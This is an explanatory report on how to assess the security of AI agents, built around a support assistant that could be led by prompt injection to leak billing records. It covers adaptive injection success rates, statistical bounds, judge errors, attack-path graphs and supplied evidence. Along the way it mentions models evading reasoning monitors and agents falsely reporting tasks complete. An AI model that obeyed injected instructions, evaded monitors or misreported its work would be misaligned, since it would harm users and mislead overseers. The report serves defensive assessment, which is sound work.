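The success rate of a fixed set of attacks can be accurate for those attacks and still understate the risk, because a real attacker can discard whatever fails and keep changing the rest. CAISI measured the difference on AgentDojo, a public test set of simulated workplaces, with an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks and holding back others for the final measurement. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments that they were not designed for. The model is now old, but the weakness of testing with a fixed set of attacks is not specific to it.

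CAISI also repeated the attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Repeating an attack therefore helps even an attacker who learns nothing between attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would succeed almost every time rather than 80% of the time, so some cases must be far more resistant than others.

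Results also depend on the setting. According to VentureBeat's 2026 account of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a system that operated a graphical interface, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt without safeguards, and 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. An upper bound of 1.5% from the coding environment would have been correct there but far too low for the graphical system.

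Kaur argues mathematically that a clean test puts no upper limit on the rate of harmful behaviour in deployment without some reason to think that the test inputs resemble the real ones. If all the harmful behaviour comes from one kind of input, which is very rare in the test and very common in use, the test can be clean at any sample size while the system fails constantly in use. For the support assistant, 0 successes in 300 trials with one hidden instruction would bound the success rate of only that instruction at 1%. The bound would not cover a different instruction written by an outsider.

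### The evidential ceiling

Kaur also asks, before anyone runs an evaluation, how much it could show. The *evidential ceiling* is the largest factor by which any single result can shift the odds between the hypotheses of elevated and acceptable risk, within a fixed budget of trials. Kaur defines separate ceilings for evidence of acceptable risk and evidence of elevated risk. The strongest evidence of acceptable risk that a benchmark can produce is no harmful result in any trial.

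Let q₁ be the chance that one trial succeeds if the risk is elevated, and q₀ the chance if the risk is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is the probability of n failures under elevated risk divided by the probability of n failures under acceptable risk:

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

A value of 1 is no evidence either way, and values near 0 strongly favour acceptable risk. Rescoring or reformatting the results cannot lower the value, because processing data doesn't add information.

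In the support assistant's case, the assessor might compare the hypothesis that the new system prompt stops the attack completely (q₀ = 0) with the hypothesis that the attack still works at some rate q. The ratio, inverted so that larger numbers favour the fix, is then 1/(1 − q)ⁿ.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Ratio against a 5% rate | Ratio against a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
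| 20 | 14% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3% | 169 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 1% | about 4.8 million | 20 |

Twenty clean trials are weak evidence against a 5% rate and almost none against a 1% rate. A hundred are strong evidence against the 5% rate. The assessor shouldn't take the ratio of 4.8 million at face value, because long before the ratio gets that high, the bigger concern is that the test was broken or the trials weren't independent.

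The rarer a harm is, the more clean trials it takes to rule out. Kaur's main calculations compare a given harm rate with half that rate. At a rate of 1%, 138 clean trials double the odds in favour of the lower rate, and 458 multiply them by ten. At 0.01%, doubling the odds takes 13,862 clean trials. If trials are capped at 100,000, even an entirely clean run cannot double the odds once the rate is below about 0.0014%. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that laboratories rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

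The paper's more surprising claim is that a clean sheet can outweigh a failure. If r is the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one, a clean sheet and a single failure in n trials carry equal evidence at a rate of about

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

For 520 trials and r = 0.5, this crossing point is 0.133%. The clean sheet is stronger evidence than the single failure above that point and weaker below it. Kaur calculates that, at 1%, the clean sheet carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the single failure.

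That last comparison is easy to misread. At a rate of 1%, 520 trials should produce about five failures, so a single failure also favours the lower rate. Kaur notes that this reversal starts at twice the crossing point. In this example, the rate must therefore fall in the narrow range between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a single failure to favour higher risk, but less strongly than a run with no failures favours lower risk.

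The relative weight of successful and failed attacks changes greatly when the question is whether the system can do something at all. A reproduced successful attack then has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the test procedure reports a false success. With ε at 1%, the ratio is 100. A set of trials with no successes barely changes the odds if the behaviour is rare even in a vulnerable system. Security findings usually address this question first, and the 6 successes in step 2 already show that the tested configuration can produce the behaviour.

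Kaur's formula can also cover adaptive attacks if the assessor counts each campaign as one trial. An expert may send a hundred probes, but each is shaped by the last reply, so they aren't independent. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence. If it would succeed 90% of the time against a vulnerable system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of 9. A fixed benchmark comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need roughly 4,400 prompts with only clean responses to do the same.

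The 90% is hard to know. Kaur proposes a positive control, which means running the same attack against a system known to be vulnerable. The assessor can use the system with its old prompt, which let the attack through in 6 of 20 trials. If a new campaign also fails against the old configuration, its failure against the new one is very weak evidence that the new one is secure.

### When the judge makes mistakes

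The assessor counted successes in step 2 by searching the notes field for a random string, which leaves little room for error. Suppose instead that an AI judge read each trace and decided whether the assistant had followed the instruction. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real successes that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of failures that it correctly leaves unflagged. The measured rate mixes correct flags with false ones, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

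measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a measured 30% corresponds to (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. The formula cannot be used if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then flags successes and failures at the same rate. The correction also increases uncertainty. Applying the formula to both ends of the Wilson interval widens it from 15% to 52% to about 6% to 52%, even if the judge's accuracy is known exactly.

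*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates that accuracy from a calibration set, a collection of cases with known answers, and provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate. A small calibration set can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where a judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from 3 labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The judge's error rate also varied from 2.3% on one catalogue to 21.8% on another, so an accuracy measured on other material may not apply to support tickets.

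The control runs can be used to limit the judge's possible false-positive rate. If the judge had flagged none of the 20 tickets without hidden text, the upper bound on that rate would be 14%, measured on the same kind of ticket. Specificity could then be as low as 86%, and a measured rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of about 21%.

False flags distort results most when a single flag counts as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) criticises the usual practice of declaring an attack successful when the judge flags any of its outputs. If the judge has 90% specificity, 20 attempts at an attack that never works would produce at least one flag 88% of the time. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false flags. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs before counting a success.

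Low sensitivity makes a clean result unreliable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught roughly a fifth of the problem patterns in conversations with transaction agents, and concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate without independent human labels. An assessor who doesn't know the judge's sensitivity can't calculate an upper bound on the true rate. If the assessor knew that the judge caught 20% of successes and never raised a false alarm, 0 flags in 300 trials would give an upper bound of about 5% instead of 1%.

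### A tool call that never happened

A test can also find no failures because it never reached the protection it was supposed to test. If no email reached an outside address in any trial, the operator's filter may have blocked the messages, or the assistant may never have tried to send any.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, build this distinction into a method for testing systems made of several agents. They extract a graph from the system's code, showing which agents exist, which tools each may use, which tools each may not use, and which agents can hand work to which others. The graph gives a list of things to exercise, and there are four coverage criteria:

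- every agent that can be reached has appeared in a test;
- every permitted tool call has occurred;
- every forbidden tool call has produced an explicit record, such as a rejection, a refusal or a logged attempt;
- every possible handover between agents has occurred.

The criterion for forbidden calls matters most here because it excludes missing calls, which give no evidence that anything enforced the restriction.

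Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested ten systems. They used an AI model to write requests meant to trigger each item, and made up to five attempts per item. In the detailed results, only 45 of the 65 tool calls that the systems permitted appeared in the traces. The abstract gives 54 of 75, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. An assessor who assumed that every missing call had been blocked would therefore have reported about 20 restrictions that didn't exist.

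For forbidden tools, the researchers instead counted cases in which an agent attempted the call. This happened for 23 of 248 restrictions, in six of the ten systems. A recording stub replaced each forbidden tool, logged the attempt and returned a refusal, so the experiment measured whether agents attempt forbidden calls, not whether a real permission check would have stopped them. The zeros in the other four systems show only that no agent attempted a forbidden call in five tries per restriction. The researchers ran each evaluation once and used the same small model to write the requests and run the agents. They don't present the zeros as a guarantee.

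In one customer-service system, none of the four targeted forbidden calls occurred, but the log did contain an attempt by an agent the test wasn't targeting. The logging could therefore catch such attempts, so the zero result wasn't simply a logging fault.

When testing step 4 with an outside mailbox, the assessor can call the email tool directly, without waiting for the model to choose it. A logged refusal and an empty mailbox would show that the filter stopped that message. If the mailbox were empty but no attempt had been logged, the filter would still be untested.

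## What can be inferred from code, configuration and architecture

The assessor inferred step 3, that the support assistant can read billing records, from the permissions on the assistant's account. This is a structural inference, a conclusion about what a system can do, based on its code and settings. Structural inference covers behaviour that no test has triggered, but it can also include routes that the running system never takes.

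### From a list of parts to a possible route

For the support assistant, the work goes roughly like this:

1. **List the components.** These include the model, its system prompt, the ticket queue, the help articles, a tool that looks up records, the email tool, and the accounts under which the tools run.
2. **List the permissions.** For each account, the assessor notes what data it can read or change. For each tool, they note what arguments it accepts.
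3. **Draw the data flows.** A ticket's text enters the model's input. The model's output supplies the arguments of a lookup, the record comes back into the model's input, and the model's output then supplies the text of an email.
4. **Draw the control flows.** These show which part can start which other part. The assistant can start a lookup or an email, and the operator's filter supposedly stands between the email tool and the outside world.
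5. **Search for a route.** The assessor starts from whatever the attacker can write, here the ticket, and follows the arrows until they reach the billing records and then an outside mailbox, or run out.
6. **Note the basis of each arrow.** This may be a line of code, a setting or somebody's statement. The assessor also notes any check that stands in the way.

The route requires both kinds of flow. If the email tool could send only fixed templates, the assistant could still start the tool, but the message could not contain a billing record.

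### Four claims in one sentence

An assessor who has found the billing permission and the email tool can't yet conclude that "the assistant can leak billing records". That conclusion combines four claims, and evidence for one of them doesn't establish the next.

| Claim | In the support assistant | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| A component is present | There is an email tool, and an account with billing permissions | An inventory of the code and settings |
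| A route exists | Ticket text can influence a lookup, and a record can travel into an email | Flows traced through the code and settings |
| An attacker can use the route | An outsider's ticket makes the assistant fetch a record and send it | A test, or an argument that covers every check on the way |
| Harm follows | Someone receives billing data that they had no right to see | The contents and the recipient of the message |

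*Beyond Predefined Sinks* illustrates the difference between the first two claims with three agent tools that all contain code to run a system command. The first tool puts a value supplied through the agent straight into the command. The second overwrites that value with a constant first, so the agent has no influence on the command. The third checks the value against a list of allowed ones. A search for the command-running code alone would report all three identically.

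The preprint's analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 open-source agent projects. It found evidence that outside or agent-supplied input could influence 41% of them, and evidence of a possible guard for 13%. Its graphs label relations "may guard" and "may cross", among others, because finding a check in the code doesn't show that the check works.

The study also reproduced 22 behaviours from 13 projects under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. Protections or limits on their use kept the other 20 from qualifying as vulnerabilities under the tested conditions. The 22 cases aren't a random sample, so they don't give a vulnerability rate, but they make it hard to treat a working route as proof of harm.

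The inventory of 344 operations comes from two of these projects, and the preprint explicitly does not present them as confirmed vulnerabilities. The inventory was meant to measure how many known operations the analyser recovers. Independent reviewers had not finished labelling it, so the evaluation program does not output precision (the share of reported findings that are right) or recall (the share of real cases that the tool reports).

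The preprint's four evidence levels, described earlier, help check how far the evidence in a case has progressed. In a separate study of nine cases, five had stub evidence and four had only source-level evidence. None reached isolated execution, so none established that the outside effect occurs, but they did support narrower claims about the code.

### Matching known components

Findings from a single tool can also differ in strength. The technical report *Securing the AI Agent* describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source security scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab. One part of the scanner searches a network for known AI software, such as model servers and consoles for building agents. It first applies *fingerprint rules* to identify a component from details such as a web page's title or a hash of its icon. It then tries to read the version number and compares the result with its vulnerability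 rules. The scanner has 107 fingerprint rules and 1,443 vulnerability rules, covering 75 components.

The report separates three classes of finding:

- **Verified.** The scanner requests a dangerous path and checks that sensitive content comes back. One rule requests known agent configuration files and fires only if it receives a well-formed document. A variant fires only if the file contains what looks like a real credential.
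- **Version-based.** The scanner knows the version, and the version meets the rule's condition, such as being below 0.8.0. Of the 1,443 vulnerability rules, 1,356 have a condition of this kind.
- **Inferred.** The other 87 rules have no version condition and fire on the component's identity alone. Some describe flaws that affect every version, and others describe flaws that nobody has publicly demonstrated.

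Only the verified findings would count as observed in the three-label scheme, and even these show only that the scanner could read the file. The credential in it may have expired, or the server could have returned a decoy, as with the forged confirmations discussed earlier. A version-based finding is weaker evidence, because a distributor may have applied the fix without changing the version number, or the operator may have switched off the vulnerable feature.

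The scanner also calculates a security score by deducting points from a clean baseline according to the severity of each finding. The report mentions no adjustment for confidence. If there is none, a severe inferred finding would lower the score more than a moderate verified one, which is a good reason to quote the individual findings instead of the score.

The report claims near-zero false positives for the signatures that the rules encode, but it gives no measured precision or recall for this part of the scanner. It says the rule counts show scope, not effectiveness.

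### When the version is unknown

A scanner can recognise a component without learning its version. The report gives two accounts of what AI-Infra-Guard does then, and they don't agree.

According to the matching condition, a vulnerability rule applies if the component's version is known and meets the rule's version condition, or if the rule has no version condition. A component of unknown version could then trigger only rules without a version condition. According to a later passage, however, the engine favours recall, so it applies a rule based on the component's identity alone when it can't extract a version. The same component would then trigger every rule written for it.

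Suppose a component has 20 rules, and only one of them has no version condition. The scanner would report one finding on the first account and 20 on the second. A short list could therefore mean that the scanner skipped most of its rules, and a long one could mean that it reported flaws from many versions at once.

The second behaviour might come from how the scanner standardises versions before comparing them. According to the report's appendix, it converts an empty version to zero, which would satisfy any condition such as "below 0.8.0". This remains a guess, because the matching condition excludes unknown versions before any comparison takes place. An assessor who relies on the scanner can check by running it against a test server that hides its version and counting the findings.

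The same conversion could also make the scanner miss flaws. It turns the tag "latest" into the highest possible version, so an old installation that still carries the tag would never fall below a rule's version limit. It also turns the release candidate 1.0.0rc1 into 1.0.0. If the developers fixed a flaw between the candidate and the final release, a rule for versions below 1.0.0 would not flag the candidate, even though it has the flaw.

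### Matching the evidence to the claim

Version numbers can't reveal how an agent responds to a hidden instruction. *Securing the AI Agent* accordingly divides evidence into four classes:

- *signature evidence*, a known pattern that someone can see from outside, such as a fingerprint or an exposed file;
- *semantic evidence*, which comes from reasoning about code, metadata or declared settings;
- *behavioural evidence*, which appears only when someone interacts with the running system;
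- *statistical evidence*, which takes many adversarial trials.

These classes specify the kinds of evidence behind the report's *evidence sufficiency principle*, which requires that a procedure be able to produce the evidence its claim needs. Among procedures that meet this requirement, the report recommends the one that takes the fewest resources.

The permissions in step 3 are semantic evidence that the account is allowed to read billing records. An assessor needs behavioural evidence to show that a hidden instruction gets the assistant to read one, and statistical evidence to estimate how often the instruction works.

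The report assigns each class of evidence to a layer of the system, with signature evidence for infrastructure and behavioural evidence for agents. This division seems too neat for an attack path, because step 3 is about an agent's behaviour but much of the answer is in ordinary permission settings. The principle is more useful when the assessor applies it to each claim separately.

For tool servers, AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to read the source code. It gathers information about the project, looks for flaws, and then reviews the candidates to remove false positives. It aims to report only flaws that someone can trigger over the network, so it has to infer from the code whether outside input can reach a dangerous function before reporting it.

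### Drawing everything the program permits

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws these routes automatically for Python programs built with five common agent frameworks. Ordinary code analysis misses many of the connections in such programs because the framework makes them. For example, a programmer can connect an agent to a tool by adding the tool's name to a list. AgentFlow recognises 143 such constructs and translates them into facts, such as "this agent can call this tool" or "this agent can hand work to that one".

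It then builds three graphs of the same parts. The component graph links each agent to its prompts, model, tools, memory and control policies. The control-flow graph shows which tools each agent can call and which agents it can hand work to. In the data-flow graph, prompts feed into agents, arguments into tools and results back into agents. Agents also exchange messages and may read and write shared memory.

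In the paper's main example, a research agent can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email. Each use of the email tool requires approval. AgentFlow draws a path from the research agent to the second agent, through the approval step, to the email tool. The code doesn't determine whether any run will follow this path, because the models' outputs at run time determine whether the first agent hands over work and whether the second calls the email tool.

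AgentFlow *over-approximates* by graphing the transitions that the program's structure permits, without predicting which ones will happen. A path in the graph may never run because the system prompt never leads the model there, two necessary conditions never hold together, or a person always refuses approval.

To find security risks, the tool searches for three things together:

1. Text in a prompt can influence an agent, directly or through other agents.
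2. That agent can reach a sensitive tool through the control flows.
3. The agent can supply the tool's arguments.

By this definition, a tool behind an approval step still counts as reachable, since the approval is another point on the path. The search also stops at the tool, so finding a leak of billing records would take a longer search that follows the record from the lookup back to the assistant and then into an email. AgentFlow's graphs contain the types of connection needed for this, but a result from the standard search would not show that the record can leak.

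### How often the inferred routes were right

Wang, Hou and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 public projects, and it reported 4,357 risky paths in 238 of them (4.4%). Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 reports by reading the source code and accepted 73, a precision of 73%. The 95% interval is about 64% to 81% if the reports are independent. They may not be, because affected projects had about 18 reports each on average and similar code tends to produce similar mistakes.

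In 25 of the 27 rejected reports, the path was valid but AgentFlow was wrong about what the tool at the end could do. Thirteen involved reading local files or manipulating file paths without changing or deleting anything, seven involved read-only database queries, and five involved restricted calculators that AgentFlow had misclassified as general code execution. So 98 of the 100 sampled reports had a valid path, but only 73 also had the kind of consequence that AgentFlow reported.

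An assessor looking for leaks would probably draw that line elsewhere. Step 3 needs a read-only query, so it would be a mistake to dismiss one as harmless when assessing the support assistant. If all 20 file and database cases counted as risks, the precision would be 93%. The reviewers judged code without attacking the programs, so neither percentage measures how often attacks succeed.

To look for missed risks, the researchers inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but had produced no report. They found 9 risks, mostly where developers had written their own wrappers around tools or connected tools while the program was running. The paper doesn't give the total number of real risks, including those among all the unreported agents, so recall can't be calculated and these figures don't show that it was 91%.

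### Rules that derive an attack

The graphs in *ATAG* cover attacks as well as possible flows, because Gandhi and colleagues write rules for the attacks. Under one rule, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it receives user input, its model has a recorded weakness to a certain attack, and it lacks input sanitisation. Under another, a second agent may act beyond its intended role if its model has a suitable weakness, it interacts with the internet, and it receives output from an agent that is vulnerable under the first rule.

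The researchers applied these rules to a trip planner made of three agents. The first extracts the destination from a request, the second researches it online, and the third writes the itinerary. In the modelled attack, a planted instruction makes the second agent visit a malicious website, and the final itinerary sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose. The resulting graph lists the facts behind every step. An assessor who disputes one of these facts, such as that sanitisation is missing, can see which later steps depend on it.

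Most of the uncertainty is in the facts. The weaknesses come from a database of 44 records, which draws on three papers and the researchers' own attacks. A record that a model is weak to an attack becomes a fact about any agent that uses the model, although the system prompt and tools may change the outcome. The rules also treat a guardrail as either missing or present. If the first agent had a sanitiser that worked half the time, the fact that its guardrail is missing would no longer hold, and the route would disappear from the graph. A "may guard" relation, as in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, would keep the route visible and mark the protection as unproven.

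Small errors in the facts can also hide an attack. The published listing for the trip planner names the research agent `travelResearch` in some places and `travelRsrch` in others, presumably to save space. A reasoning engine that matches names exactly would treat these as two agents and fail to link the steps of the attack.

Gandhi and colleagues report no precision or recall. They tested the method on the trip planner and an automatic email responder, and the graphs reproduced the attacks they had carried out on both. But they had written the rules to represent those attacks, so the result shows that the rules can express them and gives little idea of how many other routes the rules would miss or wrongly report.

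### Guessing the structure from outside

An assessor without access to the code may try to infer the architecture from the system's outputs. In multi-agent systems, the messages often contain clues. For example, if agent A's answer repeats a point from agent B's, B probably sent its output to A.

Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion*, tested two ways of reconstructing who sends messages to whom. The first measures how closely the agents' outputs are related in meaning. The second gives the sequence of messages to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and asks it to infer the connections. The researchers scored both with F1, which combines precision and recall:

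F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first method scored above 0.87, and GPT-5.4 scored above 0.62. If precision and recall were equal at 0.87, about 13 of every 100 connections the method drew would be false, and it would miss about 13 of every 100 real ones. The first method's score comes from its most favourable setting, so someone without inside knowledge would probably do worse.

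Both methods also start with the messages that the agents exchanged, which is a large advantage over an ordinary customer of the support assistant, who sees only the final email. The test systems were simple. Their agents were arranged in chains, trees and stars, ran on two small models, and answered questions from standard test sets.

Cheung and colleagues also tried to mislead the methods by adding connections between agents and sending plausible but inconsequential messages along them. The better method's F1 fell to 0.62 and GPT-5.4's to below 0.38. Although these decoys count as false connections in the scoring, they are partly real for a security assessor because the receiving agent reads the extra messages. A decoy connection could perhaps carry a hidden instruction even though it had little effect on the agent's normal answers.

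In ordinary computer networks, outsiders can map the structure from traffic metadata, such as routing information and delays, without reading messages. The accuracy figures above don't apply to this technique, because the two methods they describe read the messages' contents. Even a perfect map of the traffic would show only which machines or agents communicate, not whether the assistant's account is allowed to read billing records.

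### Routes that tests miss, and routes that cannot exist

With access to the code, assessors can infer far more of what a system could do than they can observe by testing it. For example, the graphs that Kahani and Bagherzadeh extracted from code also listed the roughly 20 permitted tool calls that their tests never triggered. An attacker might trigger one of them with a request the testers hadn't thought of.

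Inference can also rule out a route, which even a long run of trials without a failure can't do. If ordinary access control blocks every request from the assistant's account to the billing database, no wording of a ticket can get a record through that account, however unpredictable the model is.

This argument works only if the assessor's model of the system is complete. The account may inherit billing permissions from a group. The assistant may have a second tool that runs under a different account. Or someone may have copied billing records into a search index or a nightly export, where the database's permissions no longer apply. Any of these would give the assistant a route to the billing records.

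An over-approximate graph can be used to rule out routes as long as it contains every possible transition. AgentFlow does not meet this condition because it over-approximates only for the constructs it recognises, as the 9 missed risks show. Results also depend heavily on the choice of tool. On the same 60 projects, AgentFlow recorded 1,222 data flows, while two older tools recorded none. An assessor who used one of the older tools and found no data flow from the ticket to the database could not have inferred from that result whether the flow existed.

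Permissions are another common gap. The analyser in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* recovered no explicit information about privileges from any of the 67 projects. Its analysis does not cover which identity a deployed program will run under or what that identity may do. Similarly, an assessor who has only the support assistant's code could find the lookup tool but not the access rights of the account it uses.

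### What step 3 rests on

The permission settings support only the claim that the account can read the records. For the attack path, three more things have to be true:

- the lookup tool runs under this account;
- the tool accepts a request for billing records, and the model can choose the relevant arguments;
- no check between the tool and the database blocks the request.

The assessor can check for each of these conditions in the tool's code and the live settings. If all three hold, the assistant has a route to the records, but the step is still inferred rather than observed. If the tool accepts only requests for order status, the account has a permission that this tool can't use. The excess permission is worth fixing, but the attack path would need another tool.

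The second condition also affects how much an attacker could obtain. If the model fills in the customer number that the tool uses, a hidden instruction could name another customer, and the attacker could reach the whole billing table. If the program instead takes the number from the ticket's verified sender, where the model can't change it, an outsider could reach only their own records, even if the assistant followed every hidden instruction. The account's permissions are the same in both cases, so the assessor has to read the tool's code or ask the operator how it works.

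## What cooperating parties supply

An assessor who asks the operator how the lookup tool works might receive a login to the test system, a copy of the tool's code, or a one-sentence email. All three come from the operator, but the assessor can check much more of the answer with the login than with the email.

### Ranking material by how far the assessor can check it

The table applies the ranking to the filter in step 4, starting with the material that is easiest to check.

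| What the operator supplies | What the assessor can do with it | What still rests on the operator's word |
|---|---|---|
| Access to run tests | Send messages through the filter and see what arrives | The tested filter matches the live one |
| Source code or configuration | Read the filter's rules | These rules are in force, and all mail passes through them |
| Raw logs | Count the messages delivered and refused | The log is complete and unaltered |
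| Selected extracts | Read some of the refused messages | The rest of the log would give the same picture |
| A summary | Read that the filter refused all outside mail last quarter | Somebody looked at the right records and counted correctly |
| A bare statement | Read "A filter prevents this" | Everything |

For steps near the top of the table, cooperation can change the label. The assessor observes the result of test messages if the operator allows them, and can infer what the rules block if the operator shares them.

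The ranking reflects how easily the material can be checked, not whether it is true. The engineer who wrote the filter may describe it accurately in one sentence, while a test system may run last year's version. Whether code ranks above logs also depends on the question, because the code shows how the filter would handle messages that nobody has sent yet, while the logs show what it did in practice, including any outages.

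Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* shows how vague a bare statement can be. It has seven yes-or-no questions for an organisation to answer about its own agent, and it requires no evidence. One question covers both whether the agent checks incoming requests for attacks and whether it sanitises its responses to prevent leaks. An operator with a good input check and no output check could easily answer yes. Google reasonably offers the tool as a way to start conversations, but the completed form would give an assessor almost no information about the filter.

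### How supplied material goes wrong

An extract can mislead even when every line in it is genuine. Suppose the operator exports every message the filter refused. The list might look the same whether the filter stopped all outside mail or half of it, because the messages that got through aren't on it. The assessor also needs the delivered messages and the search that produced the extract.

Protecting a log against tampering doesn't solve this problem. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, note that a tamper-evident log can prove that nobody altered the entries it contains, but not that it contains every entry. HANSARD is a design for recording what groups of AI agents do, so that investigators can reconstruct a harmful event afterwards. It assumes that "the record is produced by the suspects", and it would expose omissions as follows:

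1. Recorders outside the agents' control sit at five points: calls to a model, calls to a tool, messages between agents, writes to memory and handovers of work.
2. Each recorder numbers its entries in order and links each one to the last with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content.
3. The recorders continuously publish a fingerprint of the whole log, which makes later rewriting detectable.
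4. An investigator who finds entry 411 followed by entry 413 knows that an entry is missing.

An email sent by an unrecorded route would leave no gap in the numbers. If the party running the recorders is dishonest, the design can at best reveal a contradiction with someone else's records, which for the support assistant could be the receiving mail provider's log. HANSARD is a proposal with no working system, and its overhead at production speed is unknown.

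Documents also go out of date. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scores 100 agents and warns that a list of controls that is accurate this quarter may be wrong the next. It adds that a platform's score can differ by several points depending on whether it is assessed as the vendor ships it or as a customer configures it. For example, a brochure may correctly state that an email tool blocks outside addresses by default, even though the operator changed that setting months ago. Compliance certificates are a poor substitute for a current check, since in the same survey they had almost no correlation with the agents' technical defences, apart from monitoring.

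People can be sincerely wrong about systems they built themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure how well models can hack. A security company helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI disclosed the error, but if someone had asked beforehand whether an outsider could reach those services directly, it would presumably have said no. The operator's statement about the filter could also be sincere but wrong.

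The operator also benefits if the answer is that the filter works, because that ends the attack path and saves the cost of a repair. This can influence which log someone exports or how hard they look for exceptions, even if nobody lies. A statement that goes against the speaker's interest is less suspect. For example, OpenAI published a finding that its Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, at least when testers instructed the models to try. OpenAI had little to gain by inventing that. Assessors can have interests too, since a dramatic finding is good publicity for a security firm.

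### What access adds

Despite these weaknesses, cooperation can provide evidence an assessor couldn't get any other way. In 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access helped CAISI's team understand the product's architecture before they attacked the released version. The team found two vulnerabilities, but at first believed that other protections in the design made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack, and the chain worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to.

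This is the developer's own account, and it includes no comparison with a team that lacked early access, so it doesn't measure how much the access helped. It does show that knowing the architecture isn't enough without a test, because CAISI's first conclusion, a reasonable inference from the design, was wrong.

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of access more directly, using a program of the same name that checks whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone or computer. On a set of Android tasks, the program reached a verdict in 45% of cases when it could inspect only the screen, and in 82% when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly accepted 3 failed tasks in each condition.

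Complete internal logs also include events that no tester thought to provoke. After an incident in July 2026, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of its past evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An outside tester could have found similar events only by making them happen again. For the support assistant, a complete mail log for the past year would show every outside address that had received a message through that server. Neither 20 nor 300 test tickets could show that. But if the year included no attempt to send records out, the filter would still be untested.

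### The system's report about itself

An assessor can also ask the assistant which tools it has and whether it can email outsiders. Its answers are supplied material, but it may be unable to inspect the filter or its own account's permissions. If it reads in its system prompt that it can't send mail outside the company, it will probably repeat this whether or not a filter exists. It may also omit a tool or describe one it doesn't have. An attacker who can redirect its actions with hidden text may be able to influence its answers the same way.

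VeriCUA handles this problem by labelling each piece of evidence according to its source. *Attested* evidence shows the state of the task, for example in a stored file, a database record or a screenshot taken after an action. *Asserted* evidence shows what the agent intended or claimed, such as its message that the task is complete. Asserted evidence can direct further checks, but can't establish by itself that the agent met a requirement. The program first explores the device, then turns the task into a list of requirements and checks each one. When it has access to the device, it gives each requirement one of three results:

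- *met*, if at least one attested reading of stored data confirms it;
- *unmet*, if two separate checks contradict it;
- *unknown*, if the evidence doesn't settle it.

VeriCUA marks a task as successful if it finds that every mandatory requirement is met, marks it as failed if it finds that any is unmet, and otherwise abstains. In one case, an agent that was supposed to record one video recorded three clips and reported success. Two simpler checkers accepted the run, but VeriCUA read the phone's media storage and rejected it.

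Across three test environments, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. Some of these rejections were probably abstentions, because the paper's scoring generally counts an undecided task as a failure. The next table shows how often each method accepted a task the agent had failed.

| Test environment | AI judge that sees the final screenshot | Automatically written checking script | VeriCUA | Tasks on which VeriCUA reached a verdict |
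|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 wrong acceptances in OSWorld to errors in the official scoring, so its true error rate there is probably lower. These were ordinary tasks with no attacker, which suggests self-reports need checking even when nobody is trying to deceive the assessor. The researchers didn't test how accurately agents describe their own tools and permissions, but an assessor can measure that on the test copy by asking the assistant several times and comparing its answers with the real settings.

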